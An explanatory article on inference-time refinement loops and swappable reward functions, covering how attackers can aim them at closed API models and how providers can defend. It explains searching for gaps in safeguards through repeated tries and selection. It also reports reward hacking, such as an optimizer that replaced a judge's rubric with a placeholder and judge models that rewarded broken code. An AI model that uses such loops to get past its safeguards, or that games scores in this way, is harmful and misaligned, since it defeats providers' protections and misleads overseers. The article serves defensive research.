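# Inference-time refinement loops with an attacker's own reward: how they work and how API providers can defend against them

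## How a refinement loop works and where the objective enters

In a refinement loop, a language model proposes a text, something scores or criticises it, and the result shapes the next proposal. The cycle repeats at inference time, when people use a finished model, and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns one text into another. Programmers use such loops to speed up code, and companies use them to tune the instructions they give their chatbots. Other people use them to find inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, either to fix it or to exploit it. The software can be identical in all these cases, but the score differs, and whoever runs the loop chooses it.

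Many of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed, meaning that outsiders can query them but cannot obtain their weights. People use them through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a set of rules and protocols that lets software applications communicate. A program can automatically send text over the API and get text back thousands of times. Customers have black-box access, so they can see the system's outputs but not its internal workings.

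A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving help its provider wants to withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards that are "baked into the model parameters" during development, such as training a model to refuse, from those that surround the model in use, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give the withheld help anyway. Developers write their own jailbreaks and train their models to resist them, but they can't train against a failure until they have examples of it, so new jailbreaks keep turning up.

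### Self-Refine: the objective inside the prompt

The simplest form of the loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model performs every step under three different prompts. Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is the task, and $\Vert$ joins texts end to end.

1. **Generate.** The model writes a first answer: $y_0 = M(p_{gen} \Vert x)$.
2. **Give feedback.** The same model receives its latest answer along with a prompt that calls for criticism: $fb_t = M(p_{fb} \Vert x \Vert y_t)$.
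3. **Stop or go on.** The program halts after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a signal that the answer is good enough.
4. **Refine.** Otherwise the model writes a new answer with the whole history in view: $y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \Vert x \Vert y_0 \Vert fb_0 \Vert \dots \Vert y_t \Vert fb_t)$. The program then returns to step 2.

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the function could use the formula N(N+1)/2, which the next version does. Step 4 includes the history so that the model does not repeat mistakes that earlier feedback pointed out.

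The feedback prompt, $p_{fb}$, defines the objective. It gives the model a few sample criticisms to imitate, about efficiency for code or engagement for conversation. Nothing outside the model measures the quality of the output. To make the loop pursue another goal, a user has to write new sample criticisms, which the model may not interpret as intended.

Madaan and colleagues raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, using at most four rounds of refinement. GPT-4 itself judged the outputs for some of the largest gains, which is a reason to discount them a little. On the task of writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round and to 49.7 after three. On some tasks, the scores depended heavily on how specific the feedback was. When rewriting a text to reverse its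 sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 with none.

Refinement barely helped on mathematics. GPT-4's score went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. In a review of 35 failed runs on mathematics and code, only 6% of the failures were attributed to a faulty rewrite of good feedback. In the rest, the feedback had located the error wrongly or proposed the wrong fix. Feedback was therefore the weak part of the loop, and the obvious remedy was to get it from another source.

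Later models still struggled to find their own faults. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. When the models had to review their own answers over five turns, most scores barely changed; Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points. When the program told them which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Because the feedback named the items on which the answer would be graded, the larger gain shows only that a model can work towards a standard it is given. A loop can use that ability whether or not the standard is a good one.

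### The objective becomes an argument

Frameworks since then have moved the judgement from the model to a function that the user supplies. The algorithm in *GEPA* (2025), a method for improving prompts, takes an evaluation metric and a feedback function as inputs, along with the data and the budget. Two later interfaces show this arrangement clearly.

The first is promptolution, an open-source library that Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025) present in *promptolution*. A "task" scores prompts, an "optimizer" rewrites them, and a user can replace either one without changing the other. One task compares answers with correct labels, another has a second model grade them, and a third, the reward task, runs a function the user supplies. According to the code reference, Promptolution's *Tasks*, that function takes the text a model has produced, plus any columns of data the user wants to pass along,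 and returns a single number, which the optimizers try to maximise whatever it measures.

Promptolution's *Getting Started* tutorial gives a harmless example, in which the loop refines a prompt that makes a small model summarise news articles in JSON. The reward function gives 0.3 for valid JSON, a total of 0.4 for three required fields, 0.2 for a summary under 200 characters and 0.1 for a permitted category. The starter prompt averaged 0.812 and the best rewrite 0.848. The tutorial advertises a rise from about 70% to over 84%, but the 70% belongs to one of the worst rewrites, so the real improvement was modest. The function also mistakenly gives an empty JSON object 0.5, because it counts a missing summary as a short one. The tutorial tells readers to "change the reward function to optimize for anything!"

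In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) generalised the idea from prompts to any text. The user supplies an evaluator, a function $f(x, e) = (s, \iota)$ that takes a candidate text $x$ and, if the user has any, an example $e$ to try it on. It returns a score $s$, where higher is better, and optional "side information" $\iota$, such as an error message, a list of failed tests or a picture of the result. A model called the proposer reads the score and the side information and writes the next candidate. GEPA's documentation page, *optimize anything*, marks the evaluator as the only required argument. The starting text is optional if the user describes the goal in words. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this design with Self-Refine, whose self-critique they call hardcoded.

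| | What the loop refines | What the scorer takes in | What the scorer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | an answer | the task and the latest answer | written criticism, from the same model |
| promptolution, reward task | a prompt | the text that a model wrote from the prompt | one number |
| optimize_anything | any text | the candidate and, in some modes, an example | a number and optional side information |

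A swappable objective is a scorer that the user can replace without changing anything else. In the conference abstract for *optimize anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues argue that their tool is general because "the underlying loop is the same in every case", whether the text is a prompt, a program or the design of an agent. They are surely right, and the loop also stays the same when the user's purpose changes. Madaan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that bad actors might steer a model towards toxic text this way and that their method did nothing to prevent it.

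### One loop, two scorers

Suppose a shop wants a short description of a water bottle. Its scorer is a few lines of code. It gives 0.2 for each of four required facts, which it detects by looking for "steel", "750 ml", "dishwasher" and "guarantee", and another 0.2 if the text has no more than 20 words. Writing $k(y)$ for the number of facts in the text $y$ and $w(y)$ for its word count, the reward is

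$$R_1(y) = 0.2\,k(y) + 0.2\cdot[\,w(y) \le 20\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The scorer also returns a line of side information saying what is missing. An invented run might go as follows.

In the first round, the model writes, "Meet the bottle for long days outdoors, at the office or on the road, with a steel body that feels wonderful in your hand." That has one fact and 24 words, so it scores 0.2. The side information lists the three missing facts and the excess length. In the second round, the model writes, "This steel bottle holds 750 ml and goes in the dishwasher, so it suits long days outdoors and busy weeks at the office." That has three facts but is still too long at 23 words, so it scores 0.6. In the third round, the model writes, "Steel bottle, 750 ml, dishwasher-safe, two-year guarantee." That scores 1.0, and the loop stops.

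Now the shop replaces only the scorer. The new scorer, $R_2$, gives 0.2 for each "you" or "your", up to five, and ignores facts and length. From the same first draft, the second round might produce "Meet the bottle you can take wherever you go, with a steel body that feels wonderful in your hand", and the third "You fill your bottle, you close your bag, and you are off."

| Text | Score under $R_1$ (facts and length) | Score under $R_2$ (addressing the reader) |
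|---|---|---|
| Shared first draft | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second round, run with $R_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third round, run with $R_1$ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second round, run with $R_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third round, run with $R_2$ | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each run ends with a text that gets a perfect score from the scorer used in that run and a poor score from the other. The second run never mentions the guarantee, and its final text no longer mentions the steel, because $R_2$ gives no points for either. Neither scorer measures whether the text would sell a bottle. The model, the software and the standing instruction to improve the text were the same in both runs.

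In this example, the loop refines the description itself. With promptolution, the shop would refine the instruction for writing descriptions, test each version on a batch of products, and average the scores.

### Target or proposer

A closed model can enter a refinement loop in two different positions. It is the target if the loop tries its candidates on the model and scores them by how the model responds. Suppose the shop has a chatbot that must never promise a refund. A tester builds a loop in which one model writes customers' questions, the chatbot answers them, and the scorer checks each answer for a promised refund. The loop is searching for a gap in the chatbot's safeguards. If the tester works for the shop, this is automated red-teaming, which means using software to look for a system's failures so that people can measure or fix them.

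The closed model is the proposer when it writes the candidates and something else scores them. All the main experiments of Agrawal and colleagues use closed models this way. GPT-5 wrote programs for packing circles into a square, and the evaluator ran each program and scored it by the sum of the radii. Gemini 3 Pro wrote routing algorithms for cloud computing, which the evaluator scored by cost. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote the instructions of a separate "executor" model, whose performance determined the reward. None of this takes special access, and the project page of GEPA, which distributes optimize_anything, lists API-only models among the cases the tool suits best.

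One model can also fill both roles. Agrawal and colleagues evolved an agent for solving visual puzzles, with Gemini 3 Flash both proposing the designs and running inside them.

The traffic a provider sees depends on its model's role in the loop. When the model is the target, the provider sees a series of inputs that approach something the model should refuse in different ways, many of them met with refusals. When the model is the proposer, the provider may see only requests to improve a piece of writing or a program. It may have no view of what the scorer rewards or which system the user eventually tries the text on.

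### What safety training still does

A provider who cannot see the scorer still has some control over the loop. Let $M_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and let $c$ be the text that the user's program sends in a given round. The reply $y$ is a draw from $M_\theta(y \mid c)$, the model's distribution over possible replies to $c$. The scorer $R$ then runs on the user's machine. It influences which replies the user keeps and what the program sends next, so it affects later values of $c$ but not $\theta$.

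Safety training shaped the weights $\theta$ before the loop began, and the loop does not change them. The model therefore has the same tendency to refuse openly dangerous requests whether the user's scorer counts words or measures harm. If the proposer refuses to write a candidate, the loop has nothing to score in that round. The filters around the model also work without access to the scorer, because they examine the text of the exchange.

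This protection has two limits. The model refuses only with some probability, and a loop gets many tries. The training also responds only to $c$. In the bottle example, the model was asked to improve a product description under either scorer. If the request and the text it asks for both look innocent, the model has no reason to refuse. Requests usually do contain some traces of the objective. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, the optimizer model received ten examples each time, each with the executor's input, its response and the reward it earned. The provider of such a model can see the rewards and perhaps guess from them what the user is after, but can't see the function that computed them.

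### Why this is not fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also use a customer's own reward and is easy to confuse with a refinement loop, but it continues the model's training and so changes its weights, $\theta$. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with their own scorers. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains that these functions evaluate responses and supply feedback signals for training. A customer's function may look much like a promptolution reward, but its output is used to update $\theta$, which affects every later reply, including replies to prompts unrelated to the training.

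Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a model that was trained to give insecure coding advice and then produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through its provider, which runs the job and can inspect the training data or decline to offer the service. A refinement loop uses only a series of ordinary requests and involves no fine-tuning job.

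The loop is also cheap to run. Zehle and colleagues describe prompt optimisation as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, which they call expensive and data-intensive. In their comparison, each optimizer could use at most one million tokens (word fragments, the unit providers bill by), which cost under $0.15 with the open model they chose. Within that limit, their best optimizer raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78.1% to 93.7%. The runs of Agrawal and colleagues cost between $1 and about $145, most of it for evaluating the candidates.

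The loop leaves the model unchanged and gives the user a text, which may remain useful afterwards, including with models other than the one that helped produce it. Agrawal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 refine a set of written instructions for working on one software project. With the finished instructions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 98.3% of tasks, up from 79.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 100%, up from 94.8%, without further optimisation.

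## How a score steers a model whose weights never change

A refinement loop computes its score outside the model, so it needs a way for that score to influence the text. The program can use the score to choose which candidates to keep. A test program or another model can add written criticism for the proposer to read. The program can also show the proposer its past attempts with their scores. Most loops combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for an improvement. The methods also differ greatly in how reliably they steer the output toward the user's objective.

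### Choosing among candidates

Best-of-n uses only selection. The program sends the same prompt $n$ times, scores the replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model receives no information about the scores.

Suppose that a single reply meets the user's standard with probability $p$ and that the replies are independent. One reply falls short with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ fall short with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

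$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a single request will almost certainly fail. A program that sends 1,000 requests will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and with 3,000 requests the probability rises to 95%.

The formula misleads when $p$ varies from task to task, as it nearly always does. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 100 puzzles in which the player must make 24 out of four numbers. A single try solved 6% of them. If every puzzle had had the same 6% chance, 50 tries per puzzle should have solved about 95%. Best-of-n solved 49%, even with a perfect checker picking the winner. Presumably the model had a fair chance on some puzzles and almost none on the others, and more tries don't help when $p$ is zero.

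Researchers also measure how far selection moves a model from its ordinary behaviour. Let $\pi$ be the model's usual distribution over replies to a prompt, and $\pi_n$ the distribution of the reply that best-of-n keeps. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\left[\log \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

Each reply that the loop keeps is some number of times likelier under the loop than under the model alone. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of those numbers, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes it as a measure of "how much optimization we have done" and gives a simple case. If a program keeps drawing replies until one falls into a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the model. For a set that the model hits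 once in 1,000 replies, that is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 with natural logarithms.

For best-of-n, the standard expression is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. To derive it, give each reply a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's replies that score lower. The rank of a single draw is spread evenly over that range. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the ratio inside the logarithm. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ draws is $-1/n$, which gives

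$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation assumes that no two draws ever tie. Papers often treated the expression as exact anyway, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, paired with a scorer that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 1 unless all $n$ replies are 0, so the true divergence rises towards $\log 2$, about 0.69, but never exceeds it, while the expression grows without limit. Once the loop reliably returns the best reply the model can give, more draws make no difference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method.

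The bound is about 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds at most about 2.3. Returns also diminish when measured by win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the kept reply beats a fresh single reply at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because the fresh one is as likely as any other to be the best of the $n+1$. Four draws can reach 80%, but it takes 99 to reach 99%.

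Blind selection can thus make a rare kind of reply common, but moving the distribution by a distance $d$ takes at least $e^d$ draws. A reply with a one-in-a-billion chance is out of reach for anyone who can't send roughly a billion requests.

### Partial credit

Loops do much better than this when the scorer gives partial credit. Suppose the shop with the water bottle now wants a four-line verse for the box, with exactly eight syllables in each line ("It keeps your water cold all day"). Say the model gets each line's count right one time in ten, independently of the other lines.

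With an all-or-nothing scorer, which gives 1 to a correct verse and 0 to everything else, a verse succeeds with probability $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. The program needs 10,000 verses on average, and every failed verse scores 0, so the scores give no measure of progress. If the scorer instead checks each line, the program can keep each correct line and request new versions of only the next one. Each line takes ten draws on average, so the whole verse takes about 40 draws, each of a single line rather than a whole verse.

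| Draws | Chance of a finished verse, all-or-nothing scorer (each draw is a verse) | Chance of a finished verse, line-by-line scorer (each draw is a line) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 58% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 100% |

In general, getting $k$ independent features with probability $q$ each takes $1/q^k$ blind draws on average, but only $k/q$ if the loop can find and keep them one at a time. With six lines instead of four, that would be a million draws against 60. This works even if the scorer returns only a total, with a quarter of a point for each correct line, because the program can change one line at a time and check whether the total rises. The bottle scorer $R_1$ gave partial credit in the same way, with 0.2 for each fact.

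The saving depends on being able to keep one feature while changing another. If the lines also had to rhyme, a new second line might spoil the first, and the search would take longer. The parts of most real texts affect each other in this way. A prompt that handles one kind of question well may handle another badly, and a program that always continues from the candidate with the best average score discards what the other candidates did well.

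Agrawal and colleagues deal with this in optimize_anything by keeping separate scores for each test example or each aspect of quality. The program keeps every candidate that is best on at least one score, even if its average is mediocre, and this set is called a Pareto frontier. To choose which candidate to improve next, the program samples from the set in proportion to how many scores each candidate is best on. It then gives the proposer results from only two or three examples, so that there is something specific to fix, and tests the new version on those examples before running a full evaluation. In the circle-packing run, this method preserved several different kinds of algorithm, including some that were behind on the main score.

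All of this relies on a proposer that can improve part of a text without damaging the rest, and models differ in that ability. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, fitting equations to data and writing prompts for summaries. For each task, every model started with the same candidates and had 30 rounds to improve them, with ten new candidates per round. Each model ran each task twice, which produced 72,000 candidates in total and cost about $500.

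A model's unaided skill at a task predicted part of its final result, but how often a run beat its own best score explained roughly twice as much of the variation. The second finding is a little circular, since a run that ends high must have improved on the way. Evidence from single steps is stronger. Models that made bigger changes to a candidate tended to finish worse, but this effect disappeared once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how often a change was an improvement. Novelty by itself did not predict success. Good optimisers made frequent small gains near candidates that already scored well, while poor ones strayed from those candidates.

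The researchers also intervened in the loop by pairing models of similar unaided skill and letting the worse refiner write some of the candidates. As its share rose, results fell steeply on route-finding and bin packing, and less consistently on prompts. The paper acknowledges that swapping models changes more than skill at refining, but the result fits the arithmetic of the verse. The most expensive model is also not always the best proposer. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, for example, made large gains at moderate cost. The strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the ranking is out of date.

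### Written criticism

A bare score shows the proposer that a candidate fell short, and criticism can also show where and why. Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of this extra detail by running optimize_anything with and without side information, such as error messages.

They first optimised a prompt for a dataset called Facility Support Analysis. With side information, the prompt reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 trial runs, and with the score alone it took about 600. The final test scores were 86.32 with side information and 82.5 without it. The side information here was only a separate score for each of several aspects of the answer, so the sixfold speed-up measures the effect of partial credit.

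In the other two tests, the evaluator returned more detailed diagnostics. For circle packing, it returned overlaps, boundary violations and a picture of the result. For kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, it returned compiler errors with line numbers, wrong outputs beside the expected ones, and extracts from the documentation.

| Test | Measure | With side information | Score only |
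|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | score, as a share of the best known | 100% | 94% |
| Kernels, each optimised separately | share at least 1.1 times as fast as the standard version | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Kernels, each optimised separately | average speed-up | 4.11 times | 1.15 times |
| Kernels, optimised together | share at least 1.1 times as fast | 40% | 0% |
| Kernels, optimised together | average speed-up | 1.15 times | 1.03 times |

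A few very large speed-ups must account for most of the 4.11 average, because fewer than a third of those kernels gained even 10%. The shares are more informative than the average, and they are better with side information in both settings.

In the circle-packing run, the diagnostics showed that the circles had shrunk to almost nothing, so the proposer switched to a method that calculates the best radii for given positions. When the positions were the problem, it switched again. A falling score alone would not have shown which part of the program to change. The drawback is that someone who understands the task has to decide what the evaluator should report.

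Agrawal and colleagues call side information "the text-optimization analogue of the gradient". In ordinary training, the gradient shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. Several prompt optimisers imitate this in text. They ask a model how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and then have it rewrite the prompt. The model's advice is called a "textual gradient".

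If the comparison with gradients held, wrong feedback should do a lot of damage. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Replacing the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones did not make the resulting prompts significantly worse on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out made the prompts worse only on the liar puzzles, and only when the program adopted each new prompt without testing it first. The prompts also failed to pick up the wrong answers after 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, whereas a trained model would have begun to memorise them.

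The paper attributes this to the optimiser mostly finding general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, which a model can come up with whatever the answer key says. One of the best prompts got its advice from a mistake by a second model acting as critic. In the liar puzzles, the right answer is occasionally "unknown", but the critic wrongly stated that one such puzzle had a definite solution. The optimiser turned this into a firm instruction never to give up and answer "unknown". The instruction was wrong, but it raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

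Melcer and colleagues then examined why this type of run did well. A program that wrote five new prompts per round and kept the best only if it beat the old one did significantly better than a program that accepted every rewrite. With one new prompt per round and the same check, the program was not significantly better. The advantage seems to have come from making several tries and choosing between them, which is best-of-n again. In the arithmetic task, wrong answers may also have done harm when the program used them to choose between prompts, although they had done none as feedback. That result rests on five runs per condition and was barely significant. The whole study used one model, and its comparisons of runs with a selection step could have detected only large effects.

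The two sets of results are compatible. A compiler error provides information the proposer could not have had, while improving a prompt for a science quiz mostly doesn't require such information. Criticism helps to the extent that it provides new information about the task. It is less dependable for imposing an objective, since the model may do what it would have done without the feedback.

### Past scores in the prompt

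The remaining route leaves the model to interpret the score on its own. The program puts earlier attempts into the prompt, each with its score, and asks for another. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by changing its weights so that it repeats what earned a reward. Here the weights stay fixed, so any learning has to happen as the model reads the prompt.

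Song and colleagues argue that a score can steer a model without changing its weights. Their program shows the model all its previous attempts, each with a number labelled "Reward", and no other feedback. It alternates between telling the model to try something completely different and telling it to use the record to get a higher reward. On puzzles where the goal is to make the number 24, GPT-4.1 itself supplied the reward by rating after each step whether 24 was still within reach. After 50 attempts per puzzle, the method had solved 90%, against 49% for best-of-n, 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion, which has the model write reflections on its failures. In creative writing, an automated judge preferred the method's texts to those of best-of-n 94% of the time, and to those of Reflexion 59% of the time.

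Results got worse when the researchers set all the rewards to zero or showed the model only its last three attempts. They got much worse when the model received no rewards and was merely prompted for something different each time, which is evidence that the method does more than produce varied samples. In another test, the model had to reconstruct the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training ended, with a reward for overlap with the real text. Best-of-n and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the new method kept improving for 200 rounds. The model could not have memorized these abstracts, so it must have got some information from the scores.

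Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubted that the reward was responsible for most such gains, and designed their experiments to separate it from the attempts themselves. They used two sets of programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. In each condition, the model saw its own earlier attempts, but with different scores:

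- the true reward;
- a flipped reward, so that a program that passed 90% of the tests appeared with 10%;
- a random reward;
- no reward at all.

In a further condition, the model started afresh each time, without seeing any earlier attempts. With Qwen 3.5 9B, 40 tasks from each set and three repetitions, showing the model its past attempts beat starting afresh on all three sets, and the scores shown with those attempts made little difference. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems but still much better than starting afresh. True rewards differed from random or missing ones by less than 4% of the score range, and none of these differences was statistically significant, though the margins of error don't rule out small effects.

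In this set-up, a different score in an early round could lead to different attempts later. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version, in which they drew five attempts at each problem in advance and changed only the scores beside them. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. They called a pair reward-sensitive if the true rewards beat starting afresh and also beat both the random and the flipped rewards. Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive, while 133 improved whether or not the rewards were right and 213 did not improve.

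The definition somewhat favors this result, because it counts a tie between true and false rewards as insensitivity, and pass rates on short programs often tie. When attempts accumulated over the rounds, reward-sensitive cases made up up to half of the improvements on one of the programming sets. The share of 14 in 360 is best read as a finding about the effect of scores when the attempts shown with them stay the same.

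A further experiment shows where the gains come from. Without seeing the ten stored programs, Qwen 3.5 9B reproduced one of them in 16% of its replies. With the programs in its prompt, it did so in 34%, copying bad programs as well as good ones. Rewards made the model slightly more likely to repeat its best attempt and slightly less likely to repeat its worst, but the largest effect of a reward on the probability of an attempt was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. Neither marking every stored program as a failure nor telling the model to try something else reduced the copying much. But moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3% to 13%.

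An older study found that feedback did matter. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort questions into categories and told them after each guess only whether it was right. On a set of bank customers' questions with 77 categories, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Removing or inverting the feedback eliminated nearly all the gains. The results probably differ because of what the model already knows. A model can tell from the statement of a programming problem what a good answer would be, so it can improve even if it ignores the score. But it can't work out from its own guesses which of 77 labels a bank gives a particular question, so it can only learn this from the feedback.

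GPT-4.1 is also probably much larger than the model Kwon and colleagues used for most of their results, and they tested nothing above 100 billion parameters. Monea and colleagues found that bigger models learned more from feedback, so we can't safely conclude that the strongest current models ignore scores in a prompt. But improvement in a refinement loop does not show that the reward caused it. One way to check is to run the loop again with random rewards and compare the results.

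### What this means for a swapped reward

Suppose the shop changes only its scorer, replacing the one for facts and length with the one that counts "you" and "your". If its program just lists old descriptions with their new scores and prompts the model for a better one, the model may well produce another description like those on the list, because the request is still for a product description and the model already tends to write those in a certain way. Kwon and colleagues expect scores in the prompt to have the least effect in cases like this, where the objective conflicts with the model's existing tendencies.

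The new score has much more influence if the program uses it to choose what the model sees. In the programming experiments, showing the model only its highest-scoring attempts worked better than showing it the lowest-scoring ones. Monea and colleagues likewise got their best results by deleting every wrong guess from the record, and found that models learned poorly from their mistakes. In both cases, the model only had to imitate what the program had kept. Putting the score into words may also help. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with labels from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels did more harm than flipping the numbers had, which suggests that the labels influenced the model more.

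Selection therefore lets a user swap in any objective that a program can score, including one the model would never pursue by itself, because the model does not have to understand or accept the objective. The number of attempts needed still depends on how often the model produces something worth keeping and on whether the score rewards partial progress. A provider can train the model to produce such outputs less often. It can control whether the score rewards partial progress only when its own system is the target and the user's score depends on what that system returns, which is a reason to be careful about how much the system returns.

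## What happens when the attacker's score is wrong

A refinement loop raises whatever its scorer measures, which may not be what the user wants. Let $R(y)$ be the real value of a text $y$ to the user, and $\hat R(y)$ its score. The loop optimizes only $\hat R$, so it can raise the score without raising $R$, which is called reward hacking. For example, if an attacker uses a model to judge whether a chatbot has given help it is supposed to withhold, the loop selects replies that the model rates as successful, and some of those will be useless to the attacker.

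Some wrong scores do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that is always off by the same amount, so that $\hat R = R + c$. This scorer still ranks every text correctly, so best-of-n picks the same winner. Errors can do damage when the scorer overrates some texts more than others and the loop can produce those texts. If one draft in 500 triggers a fault that earns it top marks, a run of 1,000 drafts will probably include at least one such draft. The loop will then keep an overrated draft unless a good one also gets top marks.

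*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a working system. A judge model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser loop rewrote the judge's rubric to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. In one round, the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose with no ratings in it, and the program filled in a 3 wherever it found none. Because a 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder.

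### The essay experiment of 2024

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a loop could drift away from human judgement with no change to the model's weights. The experiment started with 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. One model played both author and judge, under different prompts. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

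The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three, which made four settings and 92 runs each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities rated the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round, except on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores improved in the later rounds.

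The gap was clear when the author and judge roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in isolation. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could apply the rubric reasonably well when it had not been part of the conversation. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they did not test that explanation directly. With 23 essays, the gap could also be real even where it was not statistically significant.

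### Newer models and known answers

Work on newer models has mostly replaced the human raters with hidden tests or known answers. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write eight short Python programs in each of twelve rounds. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. After each round, the loop kept the two highest-scoring programs to seed the next. Separate tests that did not influence the loop measured whether the programs worked.

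One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that did not touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge located the line responsible, described its effect correctly and cited it as a reason for full marks. On a second task, the counts were 37 and 41. The other two tasks showed no gap between scores and hidden test results, because Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start.

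A stronger judge did not help. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs on the interval task. When Gozel had each judge solve that task itself, Haiku succeeded three times out of three and Opus once. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a judge needs to be able to do the task it is judging. Gozel also tested a remedy, with results that fit this explanation. The judge first wrote its own solution and then compared the candidates with it. This eliminated the false successes on the interval task, but on the second task, where the judge's own solution was wrong, they rose to 50 and 75.

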